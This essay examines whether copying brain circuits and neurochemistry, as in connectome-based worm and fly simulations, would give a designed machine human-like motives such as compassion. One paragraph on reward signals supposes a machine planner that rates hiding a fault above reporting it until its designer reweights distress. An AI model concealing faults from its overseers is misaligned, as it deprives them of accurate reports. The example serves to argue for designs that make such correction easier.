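Doctors who stimulate deep parts of the human brain to treat illness occasionally cause a sudden feeling by accident. Chen and Macosko cite cases of despair, shame, extreme generosity and déjà vu in people with electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that deep structures are involved in complicated human feelings as well as in hunger and thirst.

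These cases don't show that the feelings are stored there. An electrode affects passing nerve fibres as well as nearby cells, and its effects can spread to the cortex. In the case of déjà vu, the electrode was near the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals from the hippocampus, so it may have affected the memory system directly. The cases of generosity involved Parkinson's disease, and drugs for that disease raise dopamine activity in many parts of the brain. Even in the clearest case of shame, the person had spent a lifetime learning what to be ashamed of, so a signal from the hypothalamus might have set off the feeling while the cortex supplied most of its meaning.

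Bjorn Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) describes children born without most of their cortex. They smile, laugh and fuss, and their families report that they prefer familiar people and particular toys or music. This suggests that the cortex isn't necessary for simple pleasure and displeasure, or for some interest in other people.

But these children often have small remnants of cortex, and much of the rest of their learning subsystem may be intact. Their preferences for familiar people must come from experience, so some part of their brains can learn. Families who know a child well may notice responses that strangers miss, though they may also overinterpret a smile. None of this evidence shows that the children care about anyone else's welfare. They never acquire the language or detailed understanding of other people that would make such concern easy to recognise.

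Early damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has almost the opposite effect. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both had fairly normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed little guilt, and punishment did not change their behaviour. People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still say what would be right, even if they don't do it, but these two reasoned about moral problems like much younger children.

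With only two patients, we can't be sure how common this outcome is. But both presumably had an intact brainstem and hypothalamus and a good upbringing, so innate drives and a good upbringing are probably not enough for moral development. The prefrontal cortex must contribute something. It might contain innate moral knowledge, as some critics of Byrnes could argue. Or it might be where children learn to connect their ideas to innate reactions, which would fit Byrnes's suggestion that the predictor Nora uses to recognise misery may be in this part of the brain. The cases don't favour either explanation, but they are evidence that getting the reward signals right isn't enough if a designer ignores the system that receives them.

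### Drives that depend on the cortex and on experience

Animal experiments also suggest that the cortex is involved in caring behaviour. *Dissecting social decision-making*, a 2022 review of research on oxytocin, reports that blocking the hormone's action in the insular cortex of rats changed how the rats approached or avoided stressed companions. In mice, oxytocin acting in the left auditory cortex makes a pup's distress calls more noticeable, and mothers need this effect to retrieve pups that have strayed.

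Such results could mean that the cortex makes a pup's safety valuable to its mother, or only that it helps her recognise the call, while circuits elsewhere make the pup valuable. A mother who couldn't recognise the call would ignore it even if she still valued the pup. Researchers could test this by blocking the same cortical signal and giving her another sign that the pup was in trouble, such as letting her find it cold outside the nest. If she still rescued it, the cortex had been supplying information rather than the motive.

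Even on the second reading, a designer would need to consider more than the hypothalamus. The mother's drive would be useless if her cortex could not pick out the sound. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the isolation neurons they studied receive signals from the cortex and hippocampus, although touch had the clearest effect on loneliness.

The hypothalamus can also change with experience. Chen and Macosko accept that puberty, body fat and dominance over other animals alter the strength of innate drives. They liken this to changing the value of a variable in a program, and contrast it with the much larger changes by which the cortex learns. One study they cite found that experience makes male mice more aggressive by strengthening synapses in the hypothalamus. Synapses in the cortex and hippocampus can strengthen in a similar way during learning. Asterisk describes the changes in the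 hypothalamus as tiny compared with those in the cortex, but a small change could have large effects if it alters how much an animal cares about winning, and therefore what it learns.

A designer who copied the drives of one adult would therefore get them as they were set in that person. To predict what the machine would want after a few years among people, the designer would also need to know what changes those settings.

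Addiction, for example, is a motive that involves both subsystems. Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 can reduce it, and Chen and Macosko report that these drugs act on hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem. They also affect craving through the nucleus accumbens, and they affect the response to places and cues that remind someone of an addictive drug through the hippocampus.

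Byrnes concedes that the boundary between the subsystems is partly arbitrary. This weakens any claim that the drives are all in one place more than it weakens the case for studying them separately, because researchers can follow a pathway across a boundary, as Geng and colleagues did. Byrnes would have a more serious problem if changing one drive always changed many others, or if no small group of cells had much effect on a drive. The experiments on loneliness and mating show neither problem. Nobody has done experiments that could show whether either exists for compassion in people.

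### One reward signal or many

Even if the drives have separate circuits, the brain might add their outputs together before the learning subsystem receives them. In the simplest account of dopamine in mammals, dopamine neurons broadcast a single number, the reward prediction error, to every part of the brain that uses it. The fruit fly's brain seems to work differently, since its 20 or so kinds of dopamine neuron have separate targets and respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and surroundings.

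A machine that learned separate predictions for its task and for other people's distress could adjust faster when its designer changed how much distress counts. Suppose a planner has found a fault and been told to count distress at half its value, so it rates hiding the fault at 6 and reporting it at 5. The designer then decides that distress should count in full. With separate predictions, the planner could immediately recalculate, lower its rating for hiding to 4, and report the next fault. If it had learned only the total, it would keep rating hiding at 6 until further experience corrected the rating. Separate signals would also let the designer check whether the machine had detected the distress at all.

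Mammals seem to use more than one signal. Besides the dopamine neurons that respond to reward, Liu and colleagues mention a group in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, that other researchers have linked to the unpleasantness of being alone. When isolated mice met a companion, dopamine also rose in the nucleus accumbens, where it encouraged them to seek more contact. A single number for "better or worse than expected" could not easily both make isolation unpleasant and encourage contact. Menegas and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine neurons connected to the rear of the striatum teach mice to avoid threats, which is also hard to explain as a response to reward.

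Dabney and colleagues kept the prediction error but proposed in 2020 that it is measured against higher predictions in some dopamine neurons than in others, so that together the neurons represent the whole range of rewards an animal might get and not just the average. That would still be information about a single kind of reward. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and does not signal prediction errors. If they are right, the equation for d fits many of the same observations but does not describe what the brain computes.

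The atlases can't settle whether the brain keeps its drives in separate circuits. Langlieb and colleagues found 13 clusters of dopamine neurons in the mouse, but neurons of the same type may carry different signals, and neurons of different types may carry the same one. In Byrnes's account, one thought assessor predicts how good or bad a plan is overall, and that prediction guides the choice. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of others predict particular reactions, such as crying or goosebumps, and learn from their own signals. An animal has to choose one action at a time, so it needs some way to compare its drives, but the signals that taught it about food, danger and other animals could stay separate until that comparison.

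## Whether molecules and cell properties change what an animal wants

Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but males begin to care for pups as the birth of their own young approaches. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024) reviews the roles of oestrogen and oxytocin in this change. If researchers perfectly mapped a male's circuits for attack and care before he mated, the map could still mislead them about how he would treat pups a month later.

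A circuit-level account lists the cells and their connections. Chemistry might affect what an animal wants in ways that such a list can't capture. Or a much simpler variable might produce the same effect as the chemistry.

### How a chemical signal changes a fixed circuit

Most fast signals in the brain use a chemical such as glutamate, which crosses a synapse and affects the next cell within milliseconds. A neuromodulator usually works more slowly. It attaches to receptors that start chains of reactions inside the cell. These reactions change how strongly the cell responds to other inputs, often for seconds to hours. Neuropeptides such as oxytocin and vasopressin are neuromodulators that resemble very small proteins. They can drift through tissue to cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them.

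Suppose the smell of a pup sends a signal of strength 1 to both a male's attack cells and his care cells, and the group that responds more strongly determines what he does. If the attack cells have a sensitivity of 0.8 and the care cells 0.5, he attacks. If a neuromodulator then raises the sensitivity of the care cells to 1.2, he grooms the pup instead, even though he has the same neurons and connections as before.

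*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes neuromodulation in a crab's stomach circuit as selecting connections from "a menu of possible latent circuits". On this view, a wiring diagram shows which behaviors an animal is capable of, but not which one it will perform now.

### What a worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is a good animal for checking how much a wiring diagram misses, because researchers have mapped the synapses among all 302 of its neurons. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, added a map of its neuropeptide signals. They drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second has a receptor for it, and the two have branches close enough for the peptide to travel between them. They matched peptides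 to receptors using laboratory tests of more than 55,000 possible pairings, and kept only the pairings in which the receptor responded to a fairly low concentration of the peptide.

The peptide map is much denser than the synaptic one. Even when Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues allowed signals only between neurons with branches in the same bundle, 34% of all possible connections were present, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only 5% of the peptide connections linked neurons that also share a synapse. A worm's CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet the worm dies without them. On the peptide map, they have strong connections to and from the rest of the nervous system. Some of the best-connected neurons release no fast transmitter, and earlier studies had linked two types of these neurons to sleep and arousal.

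This map shows which signals are possible, not which ones a worm uses. Randi and colleagues measured signals directly by activating single neurons with light in 113 worms and watching how the other neurons in the head responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. The predicted strengths were so far off that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Choosing the best possible strength and sign for each connection improved the match, but it was still poor. In one pair, for example, judging by the genes, the first neuron should inhibit the second, but it excites it by releasing a peptide.

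Predictions from the wiring diagram were somewhat better for mutant worms that can't release peptides normally, so some of the mismatch in ordinary worms comes from signals that the diagram leaves out. But the match was poor in the mutants too, so peptides can't be the whole explanation. The worms in the experiment were also immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them less active than usual.

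Some of the signals that depended on this kind of release arrived in less than a second. At least in an animal as small as a worm, this counts against Davidad's argument that thinking is too fast to involve chemicals that travel beyond the synaptic gap.

The worm studies are good evidence that the usual maps omit connections that affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that a model needs to include molecules. Like the usual maps, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues' map lists which neurons can affect which others, so a programmer could add it to a simulation as a second set of connections with its own speeds and strengths.

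### Aggression that outlasts provocation

Many motives outlast the events that cause them. For instance, a worm keeps fleeing for a while after an electric shock. According to *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, most mutants that lack dopamine, serotonin or related chemicals still flee as usual, but neuropeptides normally shorten the fleeing.

Aggression is the best-studied case in mice. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* describes a pattern of activity that takes more than 50 seconds to fade in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. The pattern moves further in one direction as a fight escalates and may keep a mouse aggressive between attacks.

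A line attractor works like a long valley with a level floor. A ball pushed up a side rolls back down, but one pushed along the floor stays roughly where it stops. In these mice, the distance along the floor corresponds to how aggressive the animal is. A line attractor can hold many different levels, while the self-sustaining loop that ghrelin starts in the hunger circuit can only be on or off.

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the hypothalamus produces this pattern itself or copies it from another part of the brain. The researchers held mice still and had them watch other mice fight, which produces the same pattern as fighting. They identified five neurons that contributed strongly to the pattern. After removing the other mice, they stimulated these neurons with light in two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart.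 Activity rose further with each of the first few pulses and did not fall all the way back between them. When the researchers stimulated neurons that didn't contribute to the pattern, the response quickly disappeared. The hypothalamus can therefore add up provocations by itself.

Some persistent behaviours depend on this kind of lasting activity. The neuroscientist David Anderson told the Simons Foundation (2022) that animals kept running around the edges of an enclosure while certain neurons stayed active, and went back to the centre when researchers silenced those neurons.

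The strongest evidence that molecular detail matters comes from *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, a 2024 study by Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues in Anderson's laboratory. They used gene editing to remove the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin from the aggression neurons of adult mice. The mice attacked less, these neurons stayed active for a shorter time, and the line attractor disappeared. But the neurons were only slightly less active overall and still responded to much the same animals and actions, so recording only those two properties would have shown little change.

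Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* explains that in female mice, neurons that promote sexual receptivity are about as active overall when the female is unreceptive as when she is receptive, but they form a line attractor only in the receptive phase of her cycle. Her hormones seem to change how long the activity lasts and how it builds up, which average activity would not show.

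The gene-editing study can't show how much each of the two peptides contributed, because the researchers removed both receptors together. Without them, the mice could still attack, but they fought less vigorously and, according to Mountoufaris, couldn't sustain the state needed to escalate a fight. The peptides therefore seem to control how long and how strongly a mouse wants to fight, not whether it can want to fight.

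### Replacing the molecule with a slow variable

Neurons can also produce lasting activity without slow chemicals, by exciting one another in a loop. Suppose activity in a group of neurons would fade in about 0.1 seconds by itself, but the neurons feed a fraction w of it back to one another. The activity then lasts for

T = 0.1 / (1 − w)

seconds, where "lasts" means the time it takes to fall to about a third of its starting level. With w = 0.95 it lasts 2 seconds, and with w = 0.99 it lasts 10 seconds. A loop can last as long as we like if w is close enough to 1, but small errors then have large effects:

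| Feedback, w | How long activity lasts | How long it lasts if w is 1% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 5 s |
| 0.998 | 50 s | 8.3 s |

If the feedback in the last row were 1% stronger instead, w would be above 1. The activity would then grow until something else stopped it, and a mouse like this would get angrier even while alone.

A chemical that takes minutes to clear can keep neurons active for minutes without any fine tuning. It can also work together with a loop of neurons that excite one another. If the signal between them takes 10 seconds to fade, the formula becomes T = 10 / (1 − w), and w only has to be 0.8 for the activity to last 50 seconds. If w were 1% weaker, the activity would still last about 48 seconds. Similarly, when Vinograd and colleagues tried to reproduce their results with artificial networks, those with both dense connections and slow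 transmission fitted best.

In a model, though, slow transmission is just a number that says how quickly a signal fades. A programmer could give a simulated mouse a lasting temper like this:

```
every second:
    anger = 0.98 * anger + provocation
    if a rival is present:
        the chance of attacking rises with anger
```

One provocation of strength 1 raises anger to 1, and about a third of this remains after 50 seconds. If the provocation repeats every 20 seconds, anger peaks at 1, then 1.67, then 2.11, much as the activity in the real mice built up with each pulse of light. The program has a slow variable but doesn't include oxytocin, vasopressin or receptors.

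The same approach would work for kinder motives. When Tom texts Nora that he has failed his driving test, her concern has to last until evening if she is going to visit him then. A designer could give a machine concern that fades over a day and anger that fades in five seconds, although evolution may never have produced that combination.

Oxytocin also makes milk flow and helps a mother mouse notice her pups' cries, so one chemical can change several kinds of behaviour at once. If a programmer used a separate slow variable for each effect, each could last the right length of time, but the effects would no longer rise and fall together. Using one shared variable for all of them would fix this. That variable would represent the oxytocin level, and the model still wouldn't need to include the molecule's shape or the reactions it starts, which matter for predicting the effects of a new drug.

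### Different mechanisms with the same function

Evidence from crabs suggests that nervous systems can reach the same result by different molecular means. A small circuit in a crab produces a steady rhythm that moves food through the stomach. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated millions of versions of this circuit with different cell and synapse properties, and found that very different settings could produce almost identical rhythms. A recent study of simpler, related models, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, reports a set of circuits with closely matching rhythms in which seven of the 15 settings varied across more than 94% of their allowed range.

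Marder (2018), in an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, says that many important properties also differ two- to sixfold among real crabs. She concludes that each crab has found its own "good enough" solution.

The settings still have to work together. Suppose a rhythm works only when two settings multiply to 1. One crab has 2 and 0.5 and another has 0.5 and 2, so both are healthy. A model built from their averages would have 1.25 for each setting, giving a product of about 1.56, and would fail. Someone who copies a brain therefore needs a combination that works, and can't safely assemble one from measurements of many brains. Some settings also have to be copied more accurately than others. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that their models of the circuit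 tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical properties.

Prairie voles offer a closer comparison, because a stomach rhythm isn't a motive. These small rodents form lasting bonds with their mates, and for decades oxytocin seemed essential to that bonding. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented the preference from forming.

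For *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues bred three separate lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Each vole lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week. The researchers then tethered the partner and a stranger in different places and let the vole choose where to spend its time. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with the strangers, as normal voles do. They also usually attacked the stranger more than the partner, though males from one line showed no clear difference.

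They were also attentive parents, but the mothers had some trouble feeding their young. Fewer of their pups survived to weaning, and those that did were underweight. Mice without the receptor can't release milk, and none of their pups live beyond the day of birth. How much a molecule matters can therefore depend on the species.

The vole results seem to contradict the study of aggression in mice, but the two experiments were very different:

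| | Mountoufaris and colleagues | Berendzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Male mice | Male and female prairie voles |
| Receptors removed | Oxytocin and vasopressin | Oxytocin only |
| Where | Aggression neurons in the hypothalamus | The whole body |
| When | In adulthood | From before birth |
| Result | Weaker and less persistent aggression | Bonds with mates formed, but nursing suffered |

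Voles that never had the receptor might have developed another way to form bonds, just as mice without ghrelin may have developed another way to regulate eating. Berendzen and colleagues looked for higher levels of oxytocin or vasopressin and didn't find them, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act through one of vasopressin's receptors, which these voles still had. And the drugs in the earlier experiments might have affected other receptors.

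Removing the receptor from particular parts of an adult vole's brain would help test whether the brain compensates for its loss during development, because by adulthood it is too late for the brain to develop differently. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* reports a suitable tool, which reduced the activity of the receptor's gene in the nucleus accumbens by 87%. If the treated voles still formed bonds normally, compensation during development would be a much less likely explanation.

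A 2025 study of same-sex friendships by Annaliese Beery and her colleagues suggests that the receptor does affect how voles bond. Voles without the receptor took longer to prefer a familiar companion to a stranger, and they were less selective when they lived in a group. A model that only had to predict whether voles would eventually bond with a mate could leave the receptor out, but one that had to predict how quickly they would make friends or how they would treat strangers would need the receptor or something with the same effect.

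### Hormones that rewire a future parent

Most of the examples so far concern chemicals that temporarily change how a circuit works, but pregnancy hormones can also change the circuit itself. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari, Monaca and colleagues, 2023) examines neurons in the medial preoptic area of female mice, which also contains neurons for loneliness and mating. Oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, makes the neurons quieter but easier to excite. Progesterone makes them grow more of the small spines that receive signals, and they gain new excitatory inputs that seem to be permanent. Afterwards, the neurons respond more strongly and more selectively to pups.

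These hormones change how the mouse treats pups before she has any of her own, and the parental behaviour that pregnancy normally causes depends on the hormones acting on these neurons. A copy of her brain from before pregnancy, even with every connection reproduced perfectly, would never develop that behaviour if its designers left out the hormones or the rule by which they change the neurons.

But a designer who wanted a caring machine could start from the finished circuit and model the new connections without simulating the progesterone that produced them. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, a review, says that experience alone can also produce high levels of parental care, and that pregnancy engages the same circuitry through hormones. Hormones therefore matter much more for predicting when a mouse will start to care for pups than for building something that already does.

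The progesterone result also shows that asking how long a molecule acts can be misleading, because the motive the hormone helped create remains after the hormone is gone.

### Complicated neurons and memory inside cells

Some researchers think models of the brain need more detail because a single neuron can do much more than add up its inputs. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and found that they needed five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so much of the complexity came from that receptor.

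How much a single neuron can compute matters a great deal for estimating how much computation a brain does, but much less for what the animal wants. If each of Nora's cortical neurons can compute as much as a small network, she may be able to recognise more patterns or learn from fewer examples than a simpler model would suggest. But that extra power wouldn't make Tom's misery unpleasant to her, and an engineer who copied it would still have to decide what to reward.

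Capability can affect motives indirectly. A more capable learner might notice that a friend is pretending to be cheerful, and so feel concern about distress that a less capable learner would miss. But this is true of any capable learner, whether its abilities come from complicated neurons or a larger number of simple ones.

A related proposal is that cells store some memories internally, not only in the strengths of their synapses. In a 2014 experiment on ferrets, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues found that individual cells in the cerebellum could learn to pause their firing at a particular time after a signal, and argued that the cells stored the timing internally. A more controversial 2018 study reported that RNA from sea slugs that had received shocks made untrained slugs withdraw from touch for longer.

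If memories like these are common, a copy of only the synapses in Nora's brain might lack her attachment to Tom. That would be a serious failure in an emulation of a particular person. It would matter less to someone designing a new machine, because what a machine values doesn't depend on whether it stores those values in synapses, RNA or computer memory. The sea slugs differ slightly, because their longer withdrawal looks more like a general increase in defensiveness than a memory of a particular event. A designer could still represent that increase with a slow variable.

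Cell properties are more likely to affect motivation directly when they belong to the neurons that carry a drive. If a hunger neuron stays active for an hour because of some process inside it, that process helps determine how long the animal looks for food. A model needs to reproduce the hour of activity, but it can use any process that does so.

### A test for leaving out a detail

As with ghrelin, whether a model can do without a detail depends on what the model is for. A reasonable test would go like this:

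1. Decide which choices the model has to get right, over what period and in what circumstances.
2. Remove the detail, or replace it with the simplest thing that might do the same job. Try a fixed value first, and then a variable that rises and fades at the right speed.
3. Compare the choices of the simplified model with those of the animal or of a more detailed model. Continue for as long as the detail could have an effect, and include some extreme conditions.
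4. If the choices differ by more than those of two normal animals would, put back one property at a time until they match.

The comparison has to be between choices because the average activity of the neurons can be almost normal even when a motive has changed, as in the mice without oxytocin and vasopressin receptors. The extreme conditions are necessary because disturbances can reveal differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes. Marder reports that crabs with very different settings all cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity. The differences between the animals show only when conditions become so extreme that the rhythm breaks down.

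Removing oxytocin and vasopressin signalling fails the test for aggression in male mice, because the mice can no longer sustain a fight. Replacing the signalling with a slow variable might pass if the model only has to predict fights between healthy mice. It would fail if the model also had to predict the effect of a drug that blocks one of the receptors, unless the programmer specified how that drug changes the variable.

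Nobody can yet run this test for human compassion, because there is no detailed model of it to simplify. Until then, developers who want to copy a person's motives could model the chemistry of the hypothalamus and brainstem in more detail than that of the cortex. Those regions are a small part of the human brain, so the extra detail would require far fewer resources there, and mistakes in them are more likely to change the copy's motives.

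## Whether models built from wiring diagrams reproduce motivated behaviour

Nobody has a detailed model of human compassion, but researchers have built working models of a worm and a fruit fly from their wiring diagrams. These models allow a first test of the claim that a copy of a brain's structure will share its motives. We can check whether each model gets hungry, changes its priorities, learns from reward, or treats another animal differently from an object.

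### The worm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* since the 1980s. If wiring were enough, someone should have simulated the worm convincingly long ago. The 2014 paper *OpenWorm* describes an open project to build a family of worm models that researchers could adapt to different questions. By 2018, according to the project's later overview, it had combined neuron models with a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel.

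The main obstacle was missing measurements. The wiring map shows where the synapses are, but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit. It also omits how each neuron responds to its inputs and the peptide signals that travel outside synapses. Recordings have supplied only some of the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons at single-cell resolution.

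Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, worked around the problem for one behaviour, steering towards salt. They searched the connectome for paths from the neurons that sense chemicals to the neurons that move the neck, and cut these down to a minimal circuit. They then looked for values of the unmeasured properties that would make a simulated worm steer towards salt, and found many different models with the same wiring.

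A real worm's attraction to salt depends on its history. Worms that have gone hungry in salty surroundings later avoid salt. Tuning a model to approach salt gives it no mechanism for this change, so the model reproduces the worm's steering but not whatever makes salt attractive to the worm.

Recent models cover more of the worm. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes one that includes the shapes and connections of the neurons, the muscles and soft body, and the worm's surroundings. The simulation runs in a closed loop, so the simulated worm's movements change what it senses next. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models of this kind now reproduce basic behaviours. This is progress in modelling how worms move, but weak evidence about what they want, because a worm can crawl towards food in the same way whether or not it needs any.

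### From a connectome to a simulated fly brain

The fruit fly has provided a better test. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses into a simulation as follows:

1. Count the synapses from each neuron to every other neuron.
2. Decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. Software had already guessed each synapse's transmitter from electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They also counted dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as excitatory.
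3. Multiply each synapse count by 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if the neuron is inhibitory. This gives the strength of the connection.
4. Give every neuron the same simple rules for adding up its inputs and firing.
5. Make a chosen group of sensory neurons fire, and record which other neurons fire over the next second. Repeat this 30 times.

The rules in step 4 make each neuron a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts. When v reaches −45, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. In between, v follows two equations, with time in milliseconds:

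dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here g is the input from other neurons. Each spike adds the connection's strength to g, which then fades. Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. A single spike adds 27.5 to g and raises the second neuron's voltage by at most about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 needed to reach the threshold. Another spike five milliseconds later would make the second neuron fire, unless an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses onto it fired at about the same time.

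Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

### Which predictions held

Shiu and colleagues compared the model with earlier findings and with new experiments. In many of the new experiments, they used light to switch neurons on or off.

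| What the model predicted | What happens in real flies |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types already linked to feeding will respond to sugar | All ten do |
| Eight of those ten can activate MN9 | All ten can make a fly extend its proboscis |
| Of 106 cell types, 11 will lift the proboscis when switched on | Ten of the 11 did, and so did four of the other 95 |
| Silencing any of six cell types will make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water | Five of the six did |
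| Silencing any of five other cell types will not | Four of the five did not |
| One group of touch neurons on the antennae will strongly activate a key grooming neuron, and another group will not | Both predictions held |

The grooming result is impressive because the direct connections alone would probably have led someone to expect both groups of touch neurons to activate the grooming neuron. The two groups connect to it through 103 and 78 synapses. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from accepting very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both parts of this prediction.

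Overall, 91% of 164 predictions held. This figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from the test of cell types in the table, and most cell types don't move the proboscis. Guessing "no" every time would have been right for 87% of those cell types, compared with 95% for the model. The model was right on 84% of the other 58 predictions.

The wiring clearly contributed. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the real strengths. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) suggests that in a fly larva, the number and strength of connections determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines how inputs are routed and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, which flies use for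 learning. A copy with only roughly correct wiring might therefore respond normally overall but learn the wrong associations.

Transmitters mattered too, because bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model when Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory. The model also failed to reproduce the role of Usnea, a cell type that flies need for normal feeding. Usnea seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

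### Whether the simulated fly gets hungry

A reflex links a stimulus to a response. A motive changes how an animal responds to many stimuli, can last when none of them is present, and gives the animal a reason to learn new ways of getting what it needs. A hungry mouse will swallow food put in its mouth, but it will also press a lever it has learned to associate with food.

By this standard, Shiu and colleagues have modelled a set of reflexes. A neuron's voltage and input fade within a few tens of milliseconds, and nothing in the model records how much the fly has eaten, so the thousandth drop of sugar has the same effect as the first. The model's response depends on both sugar and bitterness, but hunger never changes the balance between them. The model can't learn from reward either, since its connections never change and dopamine works like any other excitatory signal.

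To make real flies thirsty, Shiu and colleagues kept them in a drying chamber for three hours before testing whether they would extend their proboscises to water. The model had no thirst to increase, so the researchers chose how fast its water-sensing neurons fired.

The model also can't distinguish another fly from food. The taste neurons that discourage feeding respond to low concentrations of salt and, in virgin females, to male genitals. A real female may use other senses to tell a male from salt. In the simulation, the researchers switch on the same neurons in either case, and only feeding changes.

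Adding hunger to the model might not be very difficult. Shiu and colleagues had previously found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. A programmer could add a slow variable that rises between meals and makes these neurons fire faster. In the model, 45 neurons respond when the sugar-sensing neurons fire ten times a second, and 455 respond when they fire 200 times a second, so the same drop of sugar could have a much larger effect on a hungry fly. But the hunger would come from the programmer, since the connectome would supply only the circuits that hunger acts on. These circuits might still not make the fly search for food.

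### The Eon fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly with a simulated brain. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, then goes on to eat. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reprints the company's announcement, which attributed these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the claim in similar terms.

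The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. Its description of the parts shows how much came from elsewhere:

| Part of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|
| Paths from taste and touch neurons to the neurons that trigger feeding, grooming and turning | The connectome, through the model by Shiu and colleagues |
| How strongly food or dust activates the sensory neurons | Eon's choice |
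| How much a neuron's firing changes speed or direction | Eon's choice |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate walking flies |
| Joints, forces and contact with the ground | An existing model of the fly's body and a physics program |
| Vision | A separate model of the fly's visual system, with little effect on behaviour so far |

The announcement also said that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This probably refers to the test of 106 cell types, in which the model's predictions were correct for 101. If so, the figure measures how well the model predicts whether one part of the proboscis moves, and is little evidence of how well it predicts a whole fly's behaviour.

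Dust on the simulated fly activates touch neurons, which activate the grooming circuit. The fly then stops walking to clean itself, which looks like a change in priorities but doesn't require any change in what the fly wants. Touch signals can also make real flies appear to have priorities. A fly covered in dust cleans its head before the rest of its body. Zhang, Guo and Simpson (2020), in *Spatial Comparisons of Mechanosensory Information Govern the Grooming Sequence in Drosophila*, used light to activate touch neurons on different parts of the body and found that the ratio of the inputs determined which part the fly cleaned first. A better test of priorities would be whether a starving fly leaves the dust alone until it has eaten.

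Eon Systems acknowledges that its simulated fly largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, and doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). He is also an author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, which discloses that he owns part of the company.

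Srinivas Turaga, who is independent of Eon but helped build the visual model it used, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body in the same way. He added that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the same criticism by building a deliberately absurd model. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly, randomly linking 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. Although worms have no legs, the combined model walked very much like a real fly.

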